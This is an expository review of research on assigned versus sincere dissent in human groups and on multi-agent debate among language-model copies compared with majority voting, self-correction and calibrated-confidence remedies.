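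### Evidence in favour of assigned critics

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus, in which members simply try to reach agreement. Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) cites this work among the evidence that dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy can both improve decisions.

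Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared the quality of each group's recommendations and assumptions with the average for its individual members. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. Conflict therefore seemed to help groups use abilities they already had. But a group can beat its average member by adopting its best member's proposal, so the result doesn't show that the groups found anything new.

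In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk pooled the earlier experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite it as evidence that both techniques improve group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also report that past research found both better than "expert" approaches without conflict.

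*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes the expert approach as basing a decision on analyses and proposals from staff experts. In that experiment, people read or watched an expert's analysis, a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical treatment, and then devised strategies for a company described in a case. Someone who receives a proposal with a critique has more material to work with than someone who receives the proposal alone, so an advantage for the critique over the expert approach doesn't show that opposition worked better than an equally long second opinion would have.

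Fjermestad counts 52 studies of these techniques in the fifty years after Mason's. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Most of the experimental groups were students, whereas the field studies involved practising managers, whose leaders took part in the process. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) is an exception among the experiments because it followed fast-advancing middle managers. Results also varied with whether people actively took part in the conflict or only received what it produced.

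Devil's advocacy can also have drawbacks. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and assigned each group to one technique or the other. They had sorted the members beforehand by cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to see an issue from several sides and connect them. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan. When their members were low in complexity, these groups also made worse recommendations than the others and participated less equally. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite evidence linking team conflict to lower productivity and satisfaction, as well as older arguments that a low level of conflict can be beneficial.

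None of this research shows that an assigned critic's objections work as well as a sincere critic's. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's group point out that a devil's advocate procedure also structures the discussion, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

### Sincere and role-played dissent compared

Nemeth and her colleagues published two direct comparisons of sincere dissenters and devil's advocates in 2001. The first examined what people thought about after hearing one or the other. The devil's advocate seemed to make people think of more support for the view they already held instead of considering new possibilities, which is the opposite of the role's purpose. A person who rehearses answers to an objection may become surer of the original plan, whether or not the answers are good.

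Listeners in that study did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. In the second study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore used three kinds of advocate. One was known to hold the position she had been told to argue, one was known to disagree with it, and one had an unknown position. This time they looked at the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with, and the sincere dissenter was superior to all three advocates.

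In *Better Than Individuals?*, O'Connor and Nemeth (2019) conclude that dissent stimulates divergent thought, even when the dissenter is wrong and the group doesn't value her, but that it should be authentic. Since Nemeth is an author of both the experiments and this review, results from other researchers matter.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially favoured the same alternative, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used the devil's advocate technique. The researchers measured how strongly each group preferred information that supported its favoured alternative. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate technique to prevent this bias, though this doesn't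 show that the technique was useless.

Assigned and sincere dissent can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or invest more in it. Participants first stated individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers used these preferences to form three-person groups whose members either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups of each kind a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and an assigned advocate.

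One possible reason is that the role keeps a disagreement open when members would otherwise settle it to keep the peace. If so, it makes little sense to treat assigned dissent as a substitute for sincere dissent. However, less escalation isn't always better, because a project that has done badly so far may still be the best investment available, even though money already lost is no reason to continue. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups' behaviour was rational.

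### Do people discount assigned objections?

The obvious explanation for these results is that people take an objection less seriously when they know someone was told to make it. To some extent they should. Suppose a manager is 50% sure that the electric bus plan is bad. The depot manager objects to 70% of bad plans and 20% of good ones, so her objection alone should make him 78% sure (0.7/(0.7 + 0.2)). A devil's advocate objects to every plan, good or bad, so the fact that he objects should leave the manager at 50%.

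The advocate's argument may still be informative. If he shows that the power connection is too small, his being assigned to object doesn't change that. It is therefore sensible for listeners to read little into the fact that he objected, but a mistake to discount his argument. In practice they may find the two hard to separate, especially when they can't check the argument themselves.

Nemeth and colleagues' second experiment tests one version of the discounting explanation, that listeners discount an advocate only because she may not believe what she says. If that were true, an advocate known to believe her assigned position should do as well as a sincere dissenter, but she did worse. Doubt about her beliefs therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may be part of it. Comparing the advocate known to agree with her assigned position to the one known to disagree would show how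 much this doubt matters.

The result also fits poorly with Nemeth's own account. In the interview with Schlitz, she says that the power of dissent comes from the dissenter's belief, not from the information, and that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Yet one of the advocates believed her position and listeners knew it, so belief alone evidently wasn't enough. Perhaps a challenge has less effect when the speaker would have had to make it anyway, or perhaps people argue differently when they have a role to perform. Unless the advocates and the sincere dissenters made the same case with equal persistence, the difference could come from how the speakers argued as much as from how the listeners responded.

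In the 2002 experiment with employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that confidence was an important link between dissent and the search for information. It may be that people become less sure when they discover that a colleague has sincerely reached another conclusion, and so look for evidence on both sides. An assigned advocate reveals no such disagreement, so the group can listen and remain confident. But this kind of statistical analysis doesn't establish that the change in confidence caused the change in search.

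Managers can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, but they can choose people who are likely to. Nemeth warns that demographic variety doesn't guarantee sincere dissent. She observes that American presidents appoint cabinets that are mixed in sex and ethnicity but chosen for loyalty and similar politics.

For groups that already agree, Nemeth recommends a practice from the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After deciding to buy a stock, its staff spend several days writing a case against the purchase, then must answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close as a group can get to sincere dissent without a dissenter. It demands more thought than ten minutes of playing devil's advocate, but in the interview she supports it with only this one firm's example.

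### Dissent and correct decisions

The experiments comparing sincere and assigned dissent measured thoughts, proposed solutions, information search and investment, but not whether groups reached the right answer. A balanced search for information can still end in a bad decision, and a more creative solution isn't necessarily a better one, as Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's group note. Their survey of earlier research also cites a 1992 study by Janet Sniezek in which groups with real disagreement were less overconfident, though this doesn't necessarily mean they were more accurate.

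Their own experiment in 2006 measured accuracy directly, using a hidden profile, a task in which each member's information favours a wrong answer and only the combined information reveals the right one. In the 1985 study by Garold Stasser and William Titus that introduced the method, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, compared with 18% when it was divided among them. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, but groups whose information was meant to split them into two camps chose the best option less often (12%) than groups whose information favoured a single wrong option (24%).

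A later experiment by Felix Brodbeck and colleagues was more encouraging. Groups of three chose the right option 50% of the time when every member initially preferred a different one, compared with 5% when one member disagreed with the other two and 0% when all agreed. But there were only three options, so when all three members disagreed, one of them must have preferred the right option from the start. Those groups may have succeeded because one member was already right, rather than because they disagreed.

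To separate the two, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and their colleagues used four options. They asked 447 students, in groups of three, to choose a pilot for an airline from candidates A, B, C and D. Each candidate had ten attributes, but each student saw only six of them:

| Candidate | One student's information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D (each) | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |
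| C | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |

The students all knew the same good points about A, B and D, but each knew different bad ones. For C, they mostly knew the same bad points and different good ones. In preliminary tests, 87% of people with full information chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw only one student's information.

After studying the information, the students gave it back and stated their preferences individually. The experimenters used these preferences to put them into groups, which had to reach a unanimous decision. They told the groups that members had different information and that one candidate was clearly the best. Excluding 14 groups because of problems with the videotapes, the results were:

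| Group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| All members had full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but none preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong, though almost three-quarters of those groups still failed. Having a member who was right helped more. Groups did about equally well whether one member disagreed with the other two (44% correct) or all three disagreed with one another (43%).

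The recordings suggest that disagreement helped mostly by making discussion more intense, and partly by making it less one-sided. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes for those that agreed. They also mentioned more of the available information (71% instead of 54%) and repeated it more often. Members of one group that agreed mentioned no information at all. They exchanged preferences, saw that they matched and chose the candidate they all preferred.

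The evidence that disagreement helps when no member initially favors the correct choice is statistically modest (p = 0.044). The experimenters could not assign preferences at random, so a student who preferred C despite the misleading information may have been unusually perceptive or persuasive, which could have contributed to the 62%.

The experiment included no devil's advocate, but the task shows what one might miss. Suppose all three students prefer candidate A, and one of them has to argue against him. She can mention the two bad points that only she knows. The other two students then know four good and four bad points about A, but still four good and two bad about B and D. The group may well switch to B, who is also the wrong choice. To discover that C is best, the students also have to share what they know in his favour, and an advocate whose only job is to attack A has no particular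 reason to bring it up.

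## Peer debate between models compared with simple voting

The students choosing a pilot could gain from talking because each knew facts the others didn't. Copies of one language model have no such private information. Their answers differ only because a program picks their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A debate between copies has to help in some other way, for instance by letting one copy correct its mistake after it processes a better solution.

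In experiments, peer debate usually beats a single attempt by one model, but it seldom beats simple voting on several independent attempts, which takes less compute than debate.

### How a peer debate runs

Many later designs build on the procedure of Du and colleagues, in which copies of a model first answer alone. In each later round, every copy sees its own last response and those of the others, and is prompted to revise its answer using the others' opinions as advice. All copies revise at the same time, and after a fixed number of rounds the most frequent final answer becomes the group's answer.

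In 2023 Du and colleagues reported that debate between copies of a model improved both reasoning and factual accuracy without further training. Other researchers soon added refinements, such as personas for the copies, a moderator that merges their responses, or limits on which responses each copy reads. But Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, point out that papers on new methods often compared them only with a model that had to answer straight away, and that the papers shared few test sets.

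When five debating copies of a model do better than a single copy, the vote alone might explain the improvement, because the debate ends with one. To isolate the effect of the conversation, researchers have to compare the debate's result with a vote on the answers the copies gave before reading each other's.

### Debate against a vote on the first answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with five copies of each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B (the numbers give their size in billions of parameters). Average accuracy over seven sets of questions was:

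| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Majority voting | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Both models did better in a two-round debate than alone, and they did better still with a simple vote. They did worse in longer debates, and after five rounds Qwen was less accurate than a single copy that had never debated. Voting also required fewer responses per question, five compared with fifteen for a two-round debate (five first answers and ten revisions).

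The averages hide a large difference between tasks. These are the numbers of questions that Qwen got right:

| Task | Questions | Debate, two rounds | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 76 | 99 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 300 | 266 | 282 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 219 | 216 |
| Formal logic | 126 | 70 | 68 |
| Completing a passage (HellaSwag) | 300 | 241 | 241 |
| Commonsense questions | 300 | 257 | 249 |
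| Choosing the more helpful or harmless reply | 300 | 149 | 146 |

Voting's lead for Qwen came entirely from the two mathematical tasks. On the other five, debate was level or ahead by two to eight questions. Such small differences could easily be chance, and elsewhere the paper reports 66 correct logic answers for the same debate instead of 70, which would put voting ahead. With Llama, voting beat two-round debate on five of the seven tasks, including medicine (by 3.3 points) and commonsense questions (by 5.3).

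Models write their own number in the mathematical tasks but choose from listed options in the others. Wrong numbers often differ from one another, so the right one can win a vote with little support. A single copy of Qwen got 81.4% of the arithmetic right. If five copies each have that accuracy and err independently, at least three are right 95.2% of the time and at least two 99.5%. Two right answers win whenever the three wrong ones all differ, which may be how voting reached 99% accuracy.

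Debate also made the individual copies worse at mathematics. The first round of debate lowered the average accuracy of the Qwen copies from 81.4% to 54.0% on arithmetic and from 87.1% to 77.4% on the school problems. It changed average accuracy by less than two percentage points on each of the multiple-choice tasks. Each response was limited to 512 tokens (word fragments), which may have caused the drop in mathematics by cutting off long calculations.

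The way a program extracts answers can change whether voting or debate scores higher. When Choi and colleagues asked every copy of the model to end with its answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% on GSM8K and a two-round debate scored 88.7%. With the extraction method from Du and colleagues' study, voting scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. That method can mark a correct response as wrong because it fails to find the answer in the text. Some of the early gains from debate may therefore have come from answers that were easier to extract rather than from better reasoning.

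Other forms of debate did no better overall. When a central copy merged all the responses, two rounds of debate averaged 65.5% for Qwen and 60.9% for Llama, less than one model alone. Choi and colleagues also gave copies of Qwen different personas, such as mathematician, lawyer and economist. On GSM8K, debate among these personas scored 80.3%, compared with 93.7% for a vote among them. On professional medicine, where the group included doctor and psychologist personas, debate scored 84.2% and voting 82.4%.

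### Why counting answers doesn't improve them on average

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these results. In their model of debate, each copy's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the copy gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total. A copy with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one is right with probability 2/3. In every round, each copy reads all the latest answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears.

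Suppose three copies all start at (2, 1). Their first answers can turn out in four ways:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New counts | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/27 | (2, 4) | 1/3 |
| 1 | 6/27 | (3, 3) | 1/2 |
| 2 | 12/27 | (4, 2) | 2/3 |
| 3 | 8/27 | (5, 1) | 5/6 |

Weighting the new beliefs by their probabilities gives an average of 2/3, exactly where the copies started. The same happens with any starting counts. If S is the total count, p the current belief in the right answer and N the number of answers that each copy reads, the count for the right answer is S × p and the copy expects to add N × p to it. So

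expected new belief = (S × p + N × p) / (S + N) = p

Belief in the right answer is therefore a martingale. Individual debates can move it towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average. In Batista and Griffiths's analysis of sycophantic chatbots, the user's average belief is also a martingale.

The copies still become more certain, even though no information comes in from outside, because they treat one another's guesses, and even their own, as new evidence. The total count goes from 3 to 6 to 9, so each round can move belief less than the one before. Three wrong answers in the first round lower belief from 2/3 to 1/3. If two of the first three answers are right, belief stays at 2/3, and three wrong answers in the next round lower it only to 4/9. A group whose first three answers are all wrong has an expected belief of 1/3 in every later round.

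The theorem is about the average copy's belief, not the final vote, so it doesn't strictly prove that debate can't beat voting. In the example, a majority of the three first answers is right with probability 20/27, or 74.1%. If the copies debate for one round before voting, the probability falls to 72.4%, because they then share the same counts and are more likely to be wrong together.

In this example, debate slightly hurts a group that is usually right, but it slightly helps if the copies start at (1, 2), which favours the wrong answer. An immediate vote is then right 25.9% of the time, compared with 27.6% for a vote after one round of debate.

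Choi and colleagues also prove a result about voting. If each of N copies is right with probability p, greater than 1/2, and their errors are independent, then

P(the majority is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−2N(p − 1/2)²)

For 50 copies that are each right 70% of the time, this bound guarantees that the majority vote is right at least 98% of the time. For five copies it guarantees only 33%, while the exact figure is 84%. A more general version requires only that the right answer be more likely than any other single answer. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, extra votes make that answer more likely to win, which is another example of the problem of correlated errors.

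The martingale result assumes, among other things, that all copies start with the same beliefs and read everyone's answers. The theorem does not guarantee it when the copies are arranged in a ring and read only their neighbours' answers, although accuracy in a ring-shaped debate on formal logic changed by little more than two points from one round to the next.

The mathematical model's most important assumption is that copies count answers and ignore reasons. In a real debate, they read one another's full responses. Suppose four copies approve the student's false theorem about squares and a fifth replies with the counterexample x = −3 and y = 2. In the model, this is four votes to one. A competent reader would check the counterexample and side with the fifth copy. If language models do the same, belief in the right answer should rise as the debate goes on.

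The measurements don't generally show such a rise. On most of the multiple-choice tasks, Qwen's average accuracy was nearly the same in all five rounds. The theorem predicts this, but accuracy could also have stayed flat because good and bad arguments were equally persuasive. On formal logic, accuracy fell from 49.4% after the first round to 40.5% after the fifth. Neither this decline nor the drop in mathematics is what we would expect if the copies merely counted answers or if they recognised good arguments. The experiments on why models change their answers examine this more closely.

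### Debate against revising alone

A vote on first answers gives the models no second chance. If a second attempt is helpful in itself, debate could beat the vote even though the copies learn nothing from one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this with teams of ten copies of a model, which gave a first answer and then revised it twice. All teams decided by a vote at the end, but they saw different things before each revision:

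- In debate, each copy read the answers, confidence ratings and shortened reasoning of all nine others.
- With irrelevant text, it read reasoning about unrelated problems instead.
- In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer.

One set of questions, GSM-Hard, consists of school maths problems with unusually large numbers. The other, MMLU-Hard, contains multiple-choice questions in college physics and mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 of the maths problems, and every other combination of model and test used 100 questions. Averages over three runs were:

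| Questions | Model | Single answer | Debate | Irrelevant text | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
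| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six cases. For Qwen and Ministral, it was significantly worse than the better of the two controls on both tests. The differences for Llama could be due to chance.

Qwen's result on the maths problems shows why the extra controls matter. Only 39.7% of the problems had a correct answer among the ten first attempts, so no vote on those answers could have scored higher. Debate scored 58.8%, well above that limit, but self-correction did at least as well and irrelevant text did better still. The first prompt had asked for at most four lines of reasoning, so any second attempt may have helped by giving the model more room to work. The irrelevant text consisted of sensible solutions to other problems, so it may also have contained useful methods.

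Ministral shows the opposite pattern. A vote on its first answers would have scored 27.7% on the maths problems. After the copies read one another's work, the score dropped to 18.3%, and the last round raised it only to 20.7%. In 100 cases, self-correction solved a problem that debate did not. At least one debater started with the right answer in 96 of these cases, and a majority did in 56.

### Conformity, fragility and lost answers

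Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways debate fails. The first is that the copies conform to one another. At the end of Qwen's debates on MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of copies gave their team's most common answer, compared with 81.7% after self-correction. The debating teams were nevertheless less accurate, so judging reliability by agreement would have favored the worse procedure.

The paper reports conformity as high as 85.5%, measured as the rate at which copies adopted the previous round's most common answer. This figure probably overstates conformity. When copies read irrelevant text, the measure still gives about 25% on questions with four options, the rate expected by chance, so it seems to count every copy whose answer matches the earlier majority, including those that already agreed with it.

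Another failure is fragility, in which reading other solutions disrupts a copy's reasoning without producing agreement. On the maths problems, copies of Ministral gave up right answers 70.0% of the time after reading the others' solutions, but corrected wrong answers only 10.7% of the time. The copies also agreed with each other less than they did after self-correction. On MMLU-Hard, the same model gave up right answers only 14.8% of the time, so the weakness depends on the task.

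The last failure occurs when a right answer remains after the debate but loses the vote. In Ministral's maths debates, at least one copy ended with the right answer 53.0% of the time, but the team chose it in only 20.7% of all debates. This 32.3-point gap is the largest for debate in the study. On MMLU-Hard, however, self-correction left larger gaps than debate for all three models, so such gaps are a poor argument against debate in particular. Self-correction's gaps were larger partly because its ten copies disagreed more, which made it more likely that at least one had the right option.

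Debate also used many more tokens. On the maths problems, Qwen used 18,240 tokens per problem in debate, compared with 5,396 in self-correction. The copies wrote about the same amount in both, but in debate each copy had to read nine other solutions every round. On MMLU-Hard, a single copy with a larger token allowance and instructions to check its work scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, whereas debate scored 60.7% using 17,401.

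Changing the settings did not make debate clearly better than self-correction. When each copy read only two others, debate used fewer tokens, but Qwen was still less accurate than with self-correction on both tests. With more randomness in the responses, debate scored higher on MMLU-Hard, 61.7% to 60.0%, but the difference was not significant and was mainly due to a drop in self-correction's accuracy.

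Length limits can also distort these comparisons. With a 350-token limit on MMLU-Hard responses, 82.2% of Ministral's final debate responses stopped before stating an answer in the required form. Debate scored 40.7%, compared with 67.0% for self-correction. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens removed most of that difference.

### Protecting right answers

If debate fails because right and wrong answers spread equally well, a remedy has to favour the right ones. Choi and colleagues first tried an idealised remedy, in which any copy that gives the right answer must keep it. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting. The method requires knowing the answer, so nobody can use it in practice, but it shows how much accuracy the group loses when copies abandon correct answers.

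The researchers then used the majority answer as a substitute for the truth. In one version, a copy keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. In another, it adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise revises as usual. Two-round debates averaged 76.3% with either rule, against 73.3% for ordinary debate in that comparison. Both rules still scored slightly below plain voting, which also relies on the majority answer.

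### Mixing different models

Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so a team of different models ought to have more to teach one another. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four debate methods, choosing at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama3.1-70B each time a debater had to respond. Their average scores over nine tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming were:

| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama3.1-70B only | Mixed |
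|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' method | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

For three of the four methods, the mixed team beat the better of its two models. Most of the benefit came from questions that only one of the models could solve when debating copies of itself. Relative to the average of the two models, mixing raised scores most with Exchange-of-Thought (by 8.2%) and Du and colleagues' method (6.4%), and less with the more complex ChatEval (4.0%) and AgentVerse (2.7%).

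However, these results don't show that debate was necessary. The main comparisons are with the averages of the two models. Comparing mixed debate with a vote on independent answers from both models would show how much of the gain comes from mixing alone. GPT-4o-mini also averaged 77.0% on the same tests when it answered alone and was told to think step by step, about as good as the best mixed debate. Du and colleagues' method did not include that instruction, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding it improved both ordinary and mixed debates.

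Mixing models can also hurt results. Bertalanič and Fortuna cite work by Wynn and colleagues in which accuracy fell during debate even when strong models outnumbered weak ones. A weaker model brings different errors as well as different knowledge, and the stronger models have to tell the errors from the knowledge.

### Diverse first answers and calibrated confidence

Researchers can also make the debaters' answers more varied without using another model. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers from one model and started the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. If eight answers were A, one B and one C, the debate would begin with three copies of A, one of B and one of C. This raised the share of debates in which at least one debater began with the right answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and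 from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama.

The selection also discards information. In the example, 80% of the original answers were A, but only 60% of the debaters start with A. If A is right, the selection makes the group's task harder. This may be why the method beat voting on most tests but lost to it on the full 57-subject MMLU exam (74.3% to 76.4% for Qwen and 68.7% to 71.1% for Llama). The comparison was also unequal, because the debates drew on ten first answers and the vote on five. Across ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of first answers and the gain from debating was tiny (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

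Zhu and colleagues' other remedy is to give more weight to debaters who have good reason to be confident. Each copy states its confidence from 0 to 10 along with its answer. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, and listeners weight answers by confidence, the expected belief in the right answer rises each round instead of staying constant.

For the three copies that start at (2, 1), if a right answer adds a full count and a wrong one only half, the expected belief after one round is 72% instead of 67%. If wrong answers add the full count and right ones half, it falls to 61%. Confidence messages therefore help only if the copies tend to be more confident when they are right.

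Models that haven't been trained to report their confidence accurately do it poorly. In the study by Bertalanič and Fortuna, copies of Qwen with right answers on the maths problems stated an average confidence of 99.1%, while those with wrong answers stated 97.6%. In more than half of the teams, all ten copies gave the same figure. For every model on both tests, the gap in confidence between right and wrong copies was smaller with debate than with self-correction.

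Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses and penalises others. The reward encouraged high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, and it also favoured copies that reached the right answer after reading the others. Debates that combined this training with varied first answers beat voting for both models on every test:

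| Test | Qwen, voting | Qwen, both remedies | Llama, voting | Llama, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8% | 93.2% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Commonsense questions | 80.8% | 82.8% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| HellaSwag | 76.2% | 78.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 76.4% | 76.9% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.5% | 36.1% | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88.0% | 89.0% | 83.2% | 85.4% |

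This is the best evidence here that copies of one model can gain from a debate. The improvement also carried over to the two science tests at the bottom, which the models had not trained on. Training a model only to choose well among the others' answers, without the reward for calibration, produced smaller gains in nearly every case.

The debaters' advantage over voting still can't be attributed to debate alone, because the vote used an untrained model and five answers, while the debaters had extra training, ten candidate answers and several rounds of revision. A vote among the trained models, weighted by their stated confidence, would test whether debate is still needed once their confidence is well calibrated.

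### Equal budgets and harder questions

Debate uses more computation than a vote on the first answers, so a fair comparison gives both the same amount. Zhang and colleagues did this by adjusting five debate methods to use about six responses per question. They compared these methods with voting and with a single model told to think step by step, using four models and nine tests. None of the debate methods significantly beat the single step-by-step answer in more than 14% of the 36 combinations of model and test. Du and colleagues' method won in 13.9%, tied in 44.4% and lost in 41.7%.

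Voting usually did better than both, but not on two of the tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.0% by voting, 75.4% with Du and colleagues' method and 75.9% with Exchange-of-Thought, a method that gives the debaters different roles. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, another debate method called ChatEval beat voting by 68.9% to 67.1%. Voting beat every debate method on the other five tests where it was possible. With five methods compared, one could come out slightly ahead on a test or two by luck. When Zhang and colleagues increased the budget, voting also made better use of the additional tokens.

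Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary debate tended to help more on harder tests, where the model was less accurate. On GPQA, for instance, Llama scored 31.6% with debate and 29.0% with voting. The calculation with copies starting at (1, 2) suggests one reason. When the copies are more likely to choose a wrong answer, voting reliably picks it, and anything that makes the outcome less predictable gives the right answer a better chance. Such a gain doesn't necessarily mean that the group understood the question better.

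Voting also doesn't suit programming tasks, because two correct programs may look entirely different, so there is no most frequent answer to choose. On HumanEval, a programming test, the debate method AgentVerse scored 85.6% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 78.1% for one step-by-step answer. AgentVerse also ran the programs and showed the debaters the results, which gave them information none of them had at the start. On a second programming test, AgentVerse scored 58.9%, compared with 62.3% for the single answer.

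### Larger and newer models

Debate seems to reduce mathematical accuracy less in larger models than in the seven- and eight-billion-parameter models used in most of these experiments. Choi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K with voting and 94.0% with two rounds of debate, whereas the smaller Qwen lost more than five points by debating. Three copies of GPT-4 debating scored within 1.6 points of voting on all four tests, regardless of the number of rounds.

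Debate also failed to help a larger model. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their experiment on the maths problems with Qwen2.5-32B, debate scored 58.6% and self-correction 63.0%. Unlike the small models, copies of the larger model did not give up right answers after reading the others, but 96.5% of them ended in agreement, and the right answer was present in fewer teams than after self-correction, where each copy worked separately.

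All of these are ordinary chat models from before the current generation. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could change the result in either direction, and Bertalanič and Fortuna leave the question open. These models may already catch the slips that a second attempt would have corrected, so debate would add less. They may also be better at checking another copy's argument, in which case the assumption that debaters merely count answers would be least accurate for the strongest models. An experiment to distinguish these possibilities would need questions that the model often gets wrong, and voting and self-correction groups that use as many tokens as the debaters.

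## Why models change their answers after reading one another

A model in a peer debate may change its answer because another copy made a better argument, because most of the other copies disagree with it, because a wrong argument is well written, or because the program asked it the same question again. The transcript shows a new answer in all four cases. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) points out that some earlier research counted any such change as sycophancy.

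Experimenters can separate the causes of a changed answer by controlling what the model reads before it answers again. If it reads nothing new, any change comes from the repeated question. If it sees other models' answers without their reasoning, it may conform, but it has no arguments to weigh. Adding the reasoning makes persuasion possible, and an experimenter who knows the right answers can count how often persuasion helped.

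### Asked again, shown answers or shown reasoning

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran all three versions with five copies of GPT-4o. The copies first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder form of the MMLU exam. Among the questions the researchers followed up, the copies disagreed on 1,040, which gave 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each question. Each copy then answered again in each version, always starting from its first answer.

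The researchers sorted the cases by the least information that made a copy change its answer. Once a copy had seen its peers' answers, a change counted only if the copy switched to one of those answers.

| What the copy needed in order to change | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the repeated question | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
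| Peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

In 1,687 cases the copy never changed, and the remaining 143 fitted none of these patterns.

Asking again produced twice as many changes as showing the peers' answers, and most of the net improvement. The changes that occurred only when copies saw their peers' reasoning did slightly more harm than good. Arguments may still be useful, because the last row leaves out every copy that had already changed its answer after seeing only the peers' answers, including any that a good argument would also have convinced. Over all 5,200 cases, accuracy was 42.2% after the repeated question, 44.5% with peers' answers and 45.9% with their reasoning.

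Reading one another's reasoning did not improve the group's vote. Compared with asking the models again without it, it changed 107 group answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong.

The table's rows are also less distinct than they appear. On another set of questions, GPT-4o gave different answers to identical first requests 22.4% of the time, even with the randomness setting at zero. A copy that kept its answer once might have changed it on another try, so the second row probably includes some chance variation. A random change will often match a peer's answer, because the peers run the same model.

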